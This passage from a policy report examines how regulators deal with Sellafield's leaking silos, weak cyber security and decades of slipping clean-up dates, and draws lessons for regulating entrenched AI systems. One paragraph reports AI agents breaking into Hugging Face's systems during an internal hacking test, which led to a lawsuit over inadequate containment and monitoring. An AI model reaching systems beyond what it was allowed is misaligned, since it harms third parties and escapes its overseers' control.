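- One required a programme with enough people and money to do all this, and one an overall review showing that the risk remained as low as reasonably practicable.

None of the ten actions required Sellafield Ltd to stop the leak. The company responded slowly at first, mainly because of the pandemic, and then set up a programme with 14 strands of work. In 2023 ONR's project inspector judged that the company had done enough to close all ten actions and that it now complied with Condition 34. The leak was almost twice as fast as when the company first reported it, and ONR expected it to continue until workers had removed the bulk of the waste, between 2045 and 2050.

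### Realism, or a standard bent to fit the facts?

The argument for calling this realism starts with the wording of the condition, which legally requires only what is reasonably practicable, not a watertight silo. The cracks are underground in intensely radioactive soil, and nobody knows exactly where. A repair could open a new route for the water to reach the surface, where it would do more harm. ONR accepts in its guidance that in rare cases a leak cannot be stopped, and it then expects the licensee to show why a repair is not practicable and what is being done to limit the consequences.

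The risk from the leak is also low. Sellafield Ltd modelled a leak of 25 cubic metres a day, about ten times the actual rate, lasting into the 2050s. The people most exposed would be those who eat local shellfish, and their yearly risk of death would peak at about 3 in 100 million in 2150. That is less than a thirtieth of the level ONR regards as broadly acceptable. A later version that included the nearby rivers gave higher doses, but they were still far below the legal limit. The intolerable risk at the silo comes instead from an earthquake that breaks it open above ground. If work on the leak delayed retrieval, it would prolong that risk.

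The Environment Agency was less forgiving. In 2021 it called the continuing leak "unacceptable" and objected that Sellafield Ltd had concentrated on monitoring it. The agency thought the company should try to deal with the leak before the silo was empty, especially as retrieval was already badly delayed. With ONR's support, it added requirements to the site's environmental permit, including one to find and apply the best available technique for stopping or reducing the leak. The two regulators differed partly because ONR was mainly weighing the danger to people, while the Environment Agency also has a duty to keep pollutants out of groundwater, whether or not anyone is likely to drink it.

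ONR's own assessment also shows signs of strain. One of its engineers found a "compliance gap" where water appeared to be seeping into a space above ground, and a second gap where shielding hid parts of the wall from inspection. Another specialist thought the company had not fully completed the action on underground routes, because it had no outline plan for two of them. ONR closed that action anyway and moved the unfinished work to a lower-priority list. Its chemistry specialists made 16 further recommendations. A review that Sellafield Ltd itself commissioned also concluded that the company could do more about the leak.

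Under the law as written, ONR's judgement is defensible. The company was in breach because it had failed to take certain steps to deal with the leak, and by 2023 it had done much of that work. But "compliant" is a misleading label for a store that loses more than two tonnes of radioactive water a day. It would be clearer if ONR published one finding that the company is doing what it reasonably can and another that the containment has failed.

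Under the legal test, an operator can also end up with an easier standard because it was slow, and better labelling would not fix this. If the operators had emptied the silo in the 1990s, there would be nothing left to leak, but ONR judges what is practicable today, and the decades of delay since then are part of the circumstances it considers.

One way to tell whether a regulator is being realistic or has relaxed its standards is to look at what would make it change its mind. Sellafield Ltd planned to reconsider its approach if the leak exceeded 25 cubic metres a day. An ONR inspector pointed out that anything above the 1970s peak of about 3 cubic metres a day would suggest that something other than the old cracks was failing. ONR told the company to review and justify its threshold, which it would have had little reason to do if it were merely excusing the leak.

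### A fine worth 65 minutes

ONR took a harder line on cyber security. Between 2019 and 2023, Sellafield Ltd failed to follow its own approved security plan. It did not adequately protect sensitive nuclear information on its network or arrange the required annual checks of its systems by authorised testers. The court heard that 75% of its servers were vulnerable to attack (Dalton, 2024, *Sellafield / Operator Ordered To Pay Nearly £400,000 Over Cybersecurity Failings*). There was no evidence that anyone had exploited the weaknesses, but an ONR inspector had noted in 2023 that a ransomware attack could disrupt the removal of hazardous waste and that restoring normal computer operations might take up to 18 months.

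Sellafield Ltd pleaded guilty to three offences and had to pay a £332,500 fine and £53,253 in costs (Office for Nuclear Regulation, *Sellafield Ltd fined £332,500 for cyber security shortfalls*, 2024). The fine equalled about 65 minutes of the company's £2.7 billion annual spending. It was less than the £400,000 that the company had to pay in 2023 after a worker fell from a scaffolding ladder (Office for Nuclear Regulation, 2023). It was also less than a sixth of the £2.1 million that the National Audit Office found Sellafield had overpaid in staff bonuses in 2023.

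The judge had taken the guilty plea and the company's public funding into account. The Court of Appeal explained the reasoning behind such a reduction in *R v Sellafield Limited* (2014), which dealt with two fines. One was £700,000 against Sellafield Ltd for sending radioactive waste to an ordinary landfill site. A private consortium owned the company at the time, and the fine was a little more than a week's profit. The court upheld it because the loss would fall on shareholders who could hold the directors to account.

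The other was a £500,000 fine on Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway tracks, after a train hit a car at a level crossing and seriously injured a child. Network Rail paid no dividends and put its profits back into the railway. The judges said a fine would therefore punish nobody directly and might even harm the public by reducing investment. They upheld it anyway because it could still push the directors to improve, but suggested that significant cuts to executives' bonuses when safety is poor would be a better-aimed incentive.

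The state now owns Sellafield Ltd, so a fine mostly moves public money from one account to another. A much larger fine would not solve this, because the money would have to come from the clean-up budget or from the taxpayer. A prosecution can still establish in public, and to a criminal standard of proof, that the company broke the law.

Sellafield's cyber security improved. In November 2025 the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) assessed the company against seven outcomes ONR had asked for, and lowered its level of regulatory attention on cyber security from "significantly enhanced" to "enhanced" (*Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26*, 2026). To reach the "routine" level, the company has to achieve five more outcomes, due over two years.

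The fine cannot have started this improvement, because ONR had already noticed progress during the year before the sentence, which it credited to new leadership and extra resources. The company had agreed a plan with ONR in 2023, and several senior managers, including the chief executive, left from that year onwards. The prospect of a trial may also have pushed the company to improve. Because these things happened close together, nobody can separate their effects using the record.

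### Chalk River: a regulator overruled

A Canadian case shows what can happen when a regulator stands firm over a facility that people need. The National Research Universal reactor at Chalk River, Ontario, was a major source of the radioactive isotopes that hospitals use to diagnose and treat disease. The state-owned Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) ran it, and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission regulated it.

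In November 2005 the commission renewed the reactor's licence on condition that seven safety upgrades were fully working by the end of that year. In July 2006 it renewed the licence for another 63 months, on the understanding that the upgrades were complete. But in November 2007 its staff discovered that two of the main cooling pumps were not connected to the emergency power supply, according to an independent review for the two organisations by Talisman International, a consultancy. The supply was meant to keep the pumps running after a rare but severe earthquake. It had never worked, according to an editorial by the Canadian Nuclear Society (2007).

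The reactor was already down for maintenance, and AECL extended the shutdown to connect the pumps. The commission's senior managers believed that the reactor had been running outside the terms of its licence and could not restart without an amendment. Their staff had no authority to grant one, so they had to prepare a full case for the commission's members to decide. Talisman International identified this as a key reason for the long outage, during which hospitals were running short of isotopes.

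On 11 and 12 December, Parliament passed an emergency law that allowed AECL to run the reactor for 120 days, with conditions. Every party in the House of Commons supported it. Prime Minister Stephen Harper cited the urgent need for isotopes and said that independent experts had assured him the reactor could run safely. Linda Keen, the commission's president, objected that the law in effect let a state company regulate itself, as Nuclear Engineering International reported. The reactor restarted on 16 December. The government dismissed Keen in January, and the commission regained full oversight on 11 April 2008, according to Dalton (2008), *Canadian Regulators Resume Full Oversight Of Research Reactor*.

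Politicians may have punished Keen for acting on principle, but Parliament was entitled to weigh a small chance of a reactor accident against the certain harm of delayed medical treatment, and an elected body is arguably better placed than a nuclear regulator to make that choice. The commission had also renewed the licence in 2006 without noticing that the pumps were unconnected.

The commission had a strong legal position and a clear breach to act on, but it lost within weeks because the only choice it offered was between full compliance and no isotopes. The emergency law allowed something the commission's own procedures did not, a short period of operation under conditions. If the commission had been able to grant that itself, it might have kept control of the conditions. Dependence on the reactor also strengthened AECL's bargaining position, even though AECL had failed to do the work.

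### Leverage that survives dependence

ONR's most useful power over a facility it cannot close is probably its power to refuse permission for each new step. It can withhold agreement to a major step, and it can bar the licensee from changing its arrangements without approval. Refusing permission leaves the existing facility as it was, so nobody loses a service they already have. The licensee wants to proceed, so it has a reason to produce good evidence quickly. ONR has said it may use future permissions for the swarf silo to keep up the pressure for action on the leak.

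ONR's power to refuse a new step is limited at Sellafield because that step is often the one that removes the hazard. If ONR refuses to let the company empty a compartment, the waste stays in a leaking building. Both ONR and the company know that such a refusal hurts the public more than the company.

A regulator can use *published ratings* without harming the public. ONR gives sites, and sometimes single facilities or subjects, one of three levels of attention: routine, enhanced or significantly enhanced. In 2025–26 it moved Devonport Royal Dockyard down to routine and Hartlepool power station up to the highest level. A rating worked well in the cyber security case because the company knew exactly which outcomes would change it. But the ponds and silos remain largely at the highest level and will probably stay there for as long as the waste does, so their managers can learn little from the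 rating about whether they are doing well.

ONR can also put *pressure on the owner*. It told the NDA in writing that, as Sellafield Ltd's owner, it should do more to support the company and hold it to account. An owner can do things a regulator cannot, such as replacing the board or moving money between projects. This route depends on the owner wanting the same thing as the regulator, and the NDA has its own budget and targets.

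Finally, the law places *duties on named people*. If a company commits a safety offence through the consent, connivance or neglect of a director or manager, that person is guilty too. Prosecuting that person avoids the circular flow of public money and does not interrupt the work. But prosecutors must prove the individual's part in the failure, which is difficult in a large organisation where the causes may go back decades. The threat of prosecution could also discourage capable people from taking on the worst sites. Cutting bonuses, as the Court of Appeal suggested, is a milder way to penalise the same people and needs no criminal trial.

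These methods all depend on the regulator knowing the site well and having a working relationship with the company. ONR has built its cooperative strategy, called enabling regulation, around that knowledge and relationship.

### What would work on an AI supplier?

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act gives the European Commission a series of powers over *general-purpose models*, AI models that can perform a wide range of tasks. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, and require the supplier to correct a breach or reduce a serious risk. It can also require the supplier to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Before doing so, it can open talks with the supplier and make any promises the supplier offers legally binding. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since 2 August 2026, and suppliers of models that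 were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

An order to withdraw or recall a model is the equivalent of a closure order. The threat is believable if the model has close competitors. But if the model is entrenched, hospitals and businesses could appeal to their governments for help, putting the Commission in the same position as the Canadian regulator. Governments might not even need to overrule the Commission, because it is itself a political body and could decide under that pressure not to issue the order.

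Fines are a more promising tool for AI companies than for Sellafield. The maximum for a supplier of a general-purpose model is 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, that is $1.5 billion, or about 11 days' revenue. Relative to the organisation's size, this is more than 240 times the cyber security fine on Sellafield Ltd. The fine would also fall on private investors, who can replace the people in charge, so the Court of Appeal's reasoning about Sellafield when it was privately owned applies.

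Even so, a company might decide that breaking the rules is worth the fine. Suppose one new model would bring in $10 billion a year, and the safety work the law requires would delay its launch by three months. Complying would cost the company about $2.5 billion in lost revenue. The maximum fine is $1.5 billion, so if the chance of being caught is one in two, the expected fine is at most $750 million. This comparison exaggerates the temptation, because revenue is not profit and a scandal would drive away customers. But a maximum fine much larger than Sellafield's may still be less than the gain from launching early.

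A fine also leaves the fault in place. To get it fixed, the regulator needs some control over what the supplier does next, and requiring permission for each new step may suit AI better than it suits Sellafield. AI companies release new models every few months and depend on them to keep up with competitors. If a regulator could hold back the next release until the supplier had fixed a fault in the current model, the company would have a strong reason to fix it, and existing users would keep the model they had. The EU Act does not make the release of a general-purpose model depend on prior approval, so a routine power of this kind would need new legislation. The power would also need an exception for updates that repair the fault. Otherwise the regulator would be blocking the remedy, as ONR would if it refused to let Sellafield Ltd empty the silo.

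A lawsuit can also target a supplier's internal conduct. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over an incident in July, when the company's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test of their hacking abilities. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. Because the test was internal, a court order limited to how OpenAI isolates and monitors agents during tests need not affect ChatGPT's users. But lawsuits are slow, and California filed this one after the harm had occurred.

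The table below applies lessons from regulating old nuclear sites to an entrenched AI system. The comparisons are inferences, because regulators have yet to try most of these measures on such a system.

| Remedy | What existing users lose | When it is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back the supplier's next model | Improvements, for a time | The supplier is content with the model it has |
| Bar new customers | Nothing at first | Existing customers already provide most of the income |
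| Switch off one dangerous function | That function | It is the function people depend on |
| Publish a safety rating | Nothing | Customers have nowhere else to go |
| Fine the company | Nothing directly | Breaking the rules earns more than the fine costs |
| Hold a named executive responsible | Nothing | Nobody can prove that person's part in the failure |
| Order withdrawal from a fixed future date | The system, once a substitute is ready | Nobody builds the substitute |

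Barring a supplier from taking new customers deserves more attention than it usually gets. Existing users keep the system, but the ban limits the supplier's growth and stops dependence on the system from increasing while the supplier works on the fault. The EU AI Act's power to restrict a model's availability may be broad enough to allow such a ban. The ban would not work on an open-weight model that anyone can already copy.

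An order that takes effect on a future date resembles ONR's deferred prohibition notice and the six months that the Pentagon allowed for removing Claude. Its credibility depends on whether a substitute is on the way. If no substitute is ready by then, the regulator has to choose between cutting people off and backing down, and the supplier can foresee this. The order would therefore have to require progress on the substitute from the start, with milestones that the regulator can check long before the deadline.

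## Why does removing an old hazard take decades?

Milestones help a regulator only if the operator meets them. At Sellafield, the dates for emptying the worst buildings have slipped by almost a year for every year that has passed, and the swarf silo's date has slipped by more than that. The table gives the National Audit Office's dates for the end of "bulk retrieval", when most of the waste is out and the risk falls furthest. Workers still have to clean out and dismantle the building after that.

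| Facility | Milestone set in 2011 | Forecast in 2018 | Milestone agreed by 2024 | Years left in 2011 | Years left in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnox Swarf Storage Silo | 2036 | 2046 | 2059 | 25 | 35 |
| First Generation Magnox Storage Pond | 2034 | 2033 | 2045 | 23 | 21 |
| Pile Fuel Cladding Silo | 2023 | 2030 | 2036 | 12 | 12 |

Between 2011 and 2024, the expected date for emptying the swarf silo slipped by 23 years, so it was further away in 2024 than in 2011. The cladding silo's expected completion date was 12 years away in both years.

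The three sets of dates are not strictly comparable. The 2018 dates were Sellafield Ltd's best estimates, while the 2024 dates are the latest in a range the company agreed with ONR, so comparing the two exaggerates the recent delay. The 2011 dates were milestones, like the 2024 dates, so they are a fairer starting point for comparison. Even the new dates may be missed, because in September 2024 Sellafield Ltd judged that only the swarf silo was on course and that the other two buildings needed recovery plans.

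### Where the years go

Nobody designed these buildings to be emptied, so engineers had to invent a way into each one, and they started late. Workers took the first waste out of the cladding silo in December 2023, although the 2011 plan had called for them to finish that year.

Emptying the swarf silo also depends on machines to lift the waste, a plant to treat and package it, and a store to hold it. In 2018 Sellafield Ltd expected to complete all three projects by March 2023. By June 2024 it expected to finish the store that December, the packaging plant in 2027 and the last of the machinery in 2033. The combined cost had risen from about £1.8 billion to £2.9 billion. The store will eventually fill up, so the company is planning another for 2035.

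Old equipment causes further stoppages. In the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), David Peattie, the NDA's chief executive, said that cranes had not worked as efficiently as they should. Sellafield Ltd's chief executive, Euan Hutton, said the difficulty was in connecting modern machinery to an old building. Staff carried out 12% fewer maintenance tasks in 2023–24 than five years earlier, partly because of the pandemic.

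The company was also short of staff, and it made the shortage worse by agreeing with the Treasury in 2021 to cut 2,500 jobs by 2031. It had no workforce plan to show that it could make the cuts safely. Its safety team raised serious concerns in 2022, and in late 2023 the company decided to put the workforce's ability to do the job ahead of the cuts.

Any spending above £100 million needs approval from the company, the NDA, the energy department and the Treasury. The twelve largest business cases approved in 2022–24 took an average of 8.6 months to approve, compared with about seven months in 2018. That is a small part of a 23-year delay, but a project can need approval at more than one stage. The Treasury's formal role comes at the end, so it may object after the others have settled the plan.

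One delay can lead to another. The site's vitrification plant, which turns highly radioactive liquid into glass, will be increasingly hard to keep running after 2039. To finish by then, it has to process 130 cubic metres a year. It averaged 39 in the three years to 2022–23 and processed 100 the year after. If treatment plants wear out before the old buildings are empty, the NDA may have to spend hundreds of millions of pounds on new ones to treat a small amount of remaining waste.

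These difficulties explain why the work is slow, but not why the forecasts were so inaccurate. Poor planning is part of the reason. The National Audit Office recommended in 2012 that the NDA make Sellafield allow for optimism bias, planners' tendency to assume that things will go well, but the NDA did not do so until December 2018. The budgets for the four big projects then in progress included no such allowance, and their combined cost has since risen by £1.15 billion.

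### From 23 boxes a year to 546

In March 2024 the NDA put the remaining cost of cleaning up Sellafield at £136 billion, within a range of £116 billion to £253 billion, which leaves far more room for the cost to rise than to fall. The estimate had grown by 18.8% in five years after allowing for inflation, even though completed work should reduce it. Most of the increase appeared in 2021–22, when the company reviewed its plans in unusual detail.

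Another full review added £3.9 billion, according to the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority's annual report for 2025/26. That figure is discounted, so it counts distant spending at less than face value, and the increase in actual pounds is larger. Tight budgets also led the NDA to defer some work across its sites, which saves money now but raises the total cost because the sites have to stay open longer.

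The plan for the swarf silo depends on emptying it much faster. Sellafield Ltd filled 23 boxes with its waste in 2023–24 and hopes to fill as many as 546 a year by the mid-2030s. By then it will have three machines instead of one, but each would still have to fill about 182 boxes a year, eight times as many as the first machine filled in 2023–24. The company recovered 70 tonnes in the first three and a half years, or 20 tonnes a year. At that rate, recovering 10,000 tonnes would take 500 years. Finishing by 2059 requires recovering about 300 tonnes a year.

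Clive Betts, the committee's deputy chair, told Hutton that 546 boxes did not sound feasible. Hutton replied that the silo would have three machines by then. He had said earlier that output from new equipment follows an S-curve, starting slowly and then climbing steeply. Output at the cladding silo gives this some support. Workers there filled one box in 2023–24 and 18 the next year, and Hutton wanted at least 57 the year after that. They had shown they could fill a container in about five hours. Sellafield Ltd has also found that it can pack more waste into each box from the swarf silo, which could save about 1,500 boxes and three and a half years. But a good year with new equipment is weak evidence that the company can keep up a much faster pace for decades in a decaying building.

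### Meeting the targets and missing the hazard

For three years Sellafield Ltd met between 76% and 82% of its short-term targets. Over much the same period, from 2020–21 to 2023–24, it missed ten of the 13 that mattered most for safety. The National Audit Office tracked these yearly targets, which covered emptying the ponds and silos and turning liquid waste into glass.

Both results are possible because the overall score gives no extra weight to the most important work. If a company has 20 targets and only four of them reduce the hazard, it can miss all four and still score 80%. A low target can also make progress look better than it is. In 2022–23 the swarf silo team filled 19 boxes against a minimum target of nine, which counted as 211%. The targets also affected staff bonuses, and when managers calculated that year's bonuses, they counted one missed target as met and left out another.

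Peattie told the committee that a mistake in the swarf silo could be catastrophic, and that he would not be too critical of a team that missed a target because it had put safety first. The MP Chris Kane objected that anyone could then use safety as an excuse. Peattie is right that workers should never lose money for stopping a dangerous job. That is a good reason to keep box counts out of their bonuses, but the company can still publish the shortfall separately. Sellafield Ltd also argues that, at this stage, having the equipment ready is a better sign of progress than the volume of waste removed. This is reasonable for a first attempt, but less so once retrieval is routine.

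In June 2025 the Public Accounts Committee concluded that Sellafield Ltd had made too little progress on its worst hazards since 2018. The swarf silo would probably stay extremely hazardous for longer because of the company's underperformance, according to World Nuclear News' *UK parliament committee calls for speedier Sellafield clean-up*. The committee also found that the targets did not help the government hold the company to account or let the company show meaningful progress. It saw early signs of improvement, but its chair warned that they could prove a "false dawn" (World Nuclear News).

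The government accepted all six of the committee's recommendations on Sellafield in HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes* (2025). The energy department had already begun chairing monthly performance meetings, and it promised an independent review of the NDA. The government conceded less than it seemed to on the recommendation that Sellafield Ltd publish medium-term targets and report on them every year. It set a date of March 2027, but said the NDA still had to work out how and when to publish the information.

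The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority's *Group Strategy* (2026) still gives the same long-range dates, 2045 for retrieving the old Magnox fuel and 2059 for the last of the legacy waste. In February 2026 inspectors found that work at the cladding silo had improved, but that long-term planning there "appears reactive" and that Sellafield Ltd had not planned well enough for the staff it would need (ONR's *Sellafield Site*). In 2024 the company paused the project to replace the site's 70-year-old laboratory, after spending about £265 million, and it has since repaired the old building's roof and ventilation. ONR (2026) expects the laboratory to return to routine regulatory attention in 2027 if this progress continues.

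### Hanford: dates with the force of law

The American authorities have tried to stop dates from slipping by making them legally binding at Hanford, a site in Washington State that produced plutonium for nuclear weapons from the 1940s. Production left about 56 million gallons (210,000 cubic metres) of radioactive and chemical waste in 177 underground tanks.

In 1989 the US Department of Energy, which runs the Hanford site, signed the Tri-Party Agreement with the federal Environmental Protection Agency and Washington State. The parties expected the clean-up to take about 30 years, and the agreement set enforceable deadlines, with penalties if the department missed them. The department was supposed to start turning the tank waste into glass in 1999.

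It missed that date by 26 years. Washington State sued in 2008, and the case led in 2010 to a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. The decree required the treatment plant to be fully working by 2022, but in 2016 the judge moved that deadline to 2036. The plant made its first glass in October 2025, from the less radioactive part of the waste. The parties have amended the Tri-Party Agreement hundreds of times.

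Binding dates worked better for jobs that engineers already knew how to do. Under a 1999 decree, the department had to pump liquid out of the older, single-walled tanks, many of which were thought to have leaked. By 2004 it had removed nearly all the liquid that pumps could reach and moved about 2,100 tonnes of spent fuel out of ageing pools near the Columbia River. The treatment plant, by contrast, had serious design problems that a court order could not solve, such as how to keep the waste mixed and stop hydrogen from building up. But the decree did force the department to justify its delays in court, which made it harder to let the project stall.

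Enforceable milestones can also make progress look better than it is. In 2002 Congress's auditors, then called the General Accounting Office, found that the department had met about 80% of the milestones in its clean-up agreements nationwide on time. Many of the milestones were administrative, such as submitting a report, so the score was a poor measure of how much had been cleaned up. Sellafield Ltd's scores two decades later were almost the same, and were misleading for a similar reason.

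### What would there be to clean up after an AI system?

Switching off a faulty AI system would leave behind the decisions it had influenced, the code it had written and the people who had stopped practising their skills. *Remediation* would mean repairing all of this as well as replacing the model. Nobody has yet done this for a widely used AI system, so the best evidence comes from older software.

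Replacing a model inside other systems is the most familiar part. The Pentagon moved most of its classified work off Claude in a little over six months, but ordinary software projects often go worse. The Public Accounts Committee found that the British government's major digital programmes had often failed to deliver as intended, and had repeatedly run late and over budget, because departments struggled to be well-informed customers. It added that departments increasingly rely on subscription services they do not control. Most users of commercial AI are in the same position.

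The British bank TSB shows the danger of rushing. In April 2018 it moved its five million customers to a new computer system over a single weekend. The data arrived safely, but the new system failed and many people could not reach their accounts. TSB took until December to return to normal, and regulators later fined it £48.65 million. Sellafield Ltd was more cautious at the cladding silo and started with one compartment. A hospital replacing a diagnostic model could likewise move one department first and keep the old model available in case the new one failed.

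Past decisions may take longer to correct than the software that led to them. Britain's Post Office prosecuted hundreds of its branch managers using evidence from Horizon, its faulty accounting system. A judge ruled in December 2019 that Horizon's bugs could have caused the apparent shortfalls in branch accounts. Appeals went so slowly that in May 2024 Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in a single law. The Post Office was still using Horizon then because the replacement was late.

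Reviewing a faulty AI system's past decisions could take years. Suppose a model helped decide two million benefit claims, and a caseworker needs half an hour to review each one. That is a million hours of work, which would take one person about 625 years and a team of 200 just over three years, if the agency had kept the records. During that time, some people would go without money they were owed.

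AI-written code is the closest parallel to the waste in the silos, because it stays in use after the model that wrote it is retired. If a model often wrote insecure code, retiring the model would not fix the code already installed. Programmers would have to find the affected code, repair it and check that the repair had not broken anything else.

Skills probably take the longest to rebuild. In Britain, becoming a radiologist takes medical school, two years of general hospital work and five years of specialist training. If hospitals had stopped training radiologists because AI read the scans, they could not produce new ones by the following year, even with emergency funding. Even experienced staff need practice. Hutton told MPs that people have to keep running the vitrification plant to stay good at it, which is one reason the pandemic shutdown did so much damage.

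### Where AI could be faster

Most of what slows work at Sellafield, such as radiation and the need for a different method for each pond and silo, has no equivalent in software. Engineers can copy an AI system, test a replacement on thousands of old cases and run both versions side by side. Once a repair works, a supplier can send it to every customer within hours.

AI can also do much of the replacement work. Coding agents can translate old programs, write tests and search millions of lines of code for a known fault. In the benefits example, another model could review all two million claims in days. Caseworkers could then check a random sample of 3,000, which would take 1,500 hours, less than a year's work for one person. If they found no mistakes, they could be 95% confident that the reviewing model was wrong in fewer than one case in 1,000. As many as 2,000 claims might still be wrong,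 so claimants would need a way to appeal. The reviewing model should come from a different supplier, since a model closely related to the original might repeat its mistakes.

Faster engineering shortens only part of a project. Suppose a replacement needs 15 months of technical work followed by 8.6 months of approvals, the average for Sellafield's largest business cases. If AI did the technical work ten times faster, the total would fall from 23.6 months to 10.1. The whole project would be only a little more than twice as fast, and approvals would take up most of the remaining time.

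Hanford also suggests which deadlines a regulator could enforce. An order to replace one supplier's model within a year is realistic if competitors sell good alternatives. An order to go back to human staff would be much harder to enforce if those staff no longer existed, and the regulator would probably have to keep postponing the deadline. Using AI to carry out the replacement would not help, because the organisation would still depend on AI afterwards.

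Progress reports would need to show what remains as well as what is finished. An agency that has moved 90% of its software off a faulty model might have left the hardest and most dangerous uses until last. Its report would be more useful if it listed each remaining use, how many people that use could harm and when its replacement is due.

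## How can safety be judged when the evidence is poor?

Sellafield Ltd cannot write a full list of the work that remains on its silos because it lacks a complete inventory of the waste and a reliable measure of how far the buildings have weakened. ONR must nevertheless decide whether the next piece of work is safe enough to begin.

### What Sellafield does not know

McFadden blames poor record-keeping for many of the gaps in the inventories. Workers tipped waste into the cladding silo routinely until 1964 and occasionally until 1972. The mixture differs between compartments and changes with depth, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Sellafield Pile Fuel Cladding Silo* (2022), so the top of a compartment is a poor guide to the bottom. One operator, interviewed for the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority's *The people behind the progress*, said that "every grab exposes a new layer".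 The authority's *Sellafield’s ’locked vault’ gives up its nuclear secrets* reports that some of the first objects retrieved were not what people would expect in such a store.

Engineers know the building is past its design life, but McFadden says they cannot accurately measure how much it has decayed. The waste covers much of the inner walls, and ONR expects Sellafield Ltd to learn more about their condition as the crane uncovers them. Sellafield Ltd will therefore get the best evidence about the structure only after the risky work has started.

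Engineers understand the weakness of the swarf silo better. The original building and its first extension might not withstand an earthquake of a strength expected about once in 1,000 years, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Magnox Swarf Storage Silo Retrievals Project* (2022). But engineers could not predict how the old concrete would respond to retrieval. ONR and the other bodies that backed the work accepted that retrieval might start a new leak.

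### Why 70% became 42%

Sellafield Ltd also rates its buildings and equipment, which it calls assets. An asset is "critical" if its failure would have the worst consequences. In September 2021 the company rated 70% of its critical assets as good or acceptable. The National Audit Office found that this had fallen to 42% by 2023–24.

Part of the fall came from changes to the list, because the company added some assets in poor condition and removed others in better condition. Suppose it had 100 critical assets, 70 of them sound. If it took 20 sound ones off the list and added 20 poor ones, the sound share would drop from 70% to 50%, even though no asset had deteriorated. The company also marks an asset down if spare parts and support will be hard to find, and sometimes because a minor component has worsened.

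Real decay also played a part, as many of the site's older assets continued to deteriorate. In the two categories below critical, the share in good or acceptable condition fell from about 66% to 59% over the period the auditors charted. This smaller fall may understate the effect of ageing, because moving a poor asset onto the critical list removes it from a lower category and so raises the share of that category in good or acceptable condition.

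The 42% also leaves out the 18% of critical assets whose condition the database listed as unknown in March 2024. The true share would be 52% if all of those were sound and 34% if none were. Sellafield Ltd told the auditors that half of these gaps existed because a short-staffed central team had not entered information the company already had.

The company's own safety team complained that the data were not transparent enough for setting priorities. A regulator cannot use a single percentage that combines condition, importance and the supply of spare parts to tell whether the site has become more dangerous. Tracking the same assets from year to year, and reporting additions to the critical list separately, would give a clearer answer.

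### The laboratory that everything else needs

Much of what Sellafield Ltd knows about its waste comes from its 70-year-old laboratory, and workers cannot empty the worst buildings without the laboratory's tests. The company ranks a failure of this testing service as the biggest risk to its operations, and rates it both very likely and very damaging.

In 2016 the company chose a newer laboratory at Sellafield, which was already over 25 years old, and planned to refit it to do this work until 2070. The business case put the cost at between £486 million and £1 billion, with completion expected by February 2029. Engineers then discovered that both buildings were in much worse condition than they had thought, and the estimate rose to between £1.5 billion and £1.8 billion.

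The delay also affects the plant that Sellafield Ltd is building to treat and repackage plutonium, because the old laboratory cannot do the tests needed to bring the plant into use. Those tests were due to start in 2028, but the converted laboratory could not have provided them before November 2033. When the company paused the conversion in 2024, it avoided spending more on a doubtful project but committed itself to using the old building for longer.

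In July 2026 Sellafield Ltd gave an outside firm, Cavendish Nuclear, an eight-year contract worth £113.2 million to do some of the easier work, analysing samples with very low radioactivity, according to Sellafield Ltd's *Analysis of Very Low Active and Environmental Samples* (2026). Waste from the silos is far too radioactive to fall into this category.

### How ONR decides anyway

When a licensee proposes work at a legacy facility that will raise the risk for a time, ONR considers eight factors. McFadden's list amounts to these questions:

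- How much risk will remain after the work?
- How much risk will the work create for staff and the public?
- How dangerous is it to leave the facility as it is?
- How far does the proposed method fall short of good practice?
- How uncertain are the risks?
- How much does the safety argument rely on the danger lasting only a short time?
- How does the licensee divide the task of staying safe between equipment and people?
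- Has the licensee shown that the long-term benefit justifies the short-term risk?

The items on the list have no weights, so an inspector cannot add them up into a score. Uncertainty is especially hard to weigh because it counts both for and against opening a silo. Not knowing what is inside makes the silo more dangerous to open, but it also makes it harder to argue that the waste is safe where it is.

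The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) deals with some of this difficulty by requiring the licensee to explain its decisions. *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, ONR's October 2025 guide for inspectors, reduces the legal test to two questions: what more could the licensee do to reduce the risk, and why should it not do it? For familiar problems, the licensee can usually answer both by following recognised good practice. For a novel problem, good practice is only the starting point, and the licensee has to build its case from first principles. A cost-benefit calculation may support the case but is not enough on its own, and the licensee should show how the result changes when the uncertain figures change.

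### Four decisions at the cladding silo

In 2013, Sellafield Ltd halted its plans for emptying the silo because costs were rising and nobody was sure the method would work. McFadden reports that the company blamed an overly restrictive safety culture, a reliance on complicated engineering, and poor relations between the organisations involved. Four decisions in the plan that followed show how ONR and the company acted without knowing what was inside the silo.

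Sellafield Ltd first decided to *store the waste untreated*. Good practice is to make waste chemically stable before storing it, but engineers cannot design a treatment plant for an unknown mixture, and waiting until they knew what it contained would have left the waste in a decaying building. The company chose instead to put the raw waste into steel boxes of three cubic metres each and keep them in a modern store, where a fire in one box is less likely to spread. Staff can identify the contents as they work. But somebody will still have to treat the waste before it goes to a permanent underground store. The government has not chosen a site for that store, and it will not open before the 2050s.

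Cutting the steel plates with a water jet was a smaller risk of the same kind. Nobody could predict exactly how much hydrogen the mixture would give off when it got wet, so the team measured the gas as they worked. This was reasonable because hydrogen is easy to detect and the team could stop cutting if the level rose, but it would have been a poor way to manage a danger that gave no warning.

Next, the company *added fire protection*. The silo had depended on argon to prevent a fire and had little other protection if one started anyway. Sellafield Ltd bought standard fire detectors and a system that smothers burning metal with powder, because designing special equipment would have taken much longer.

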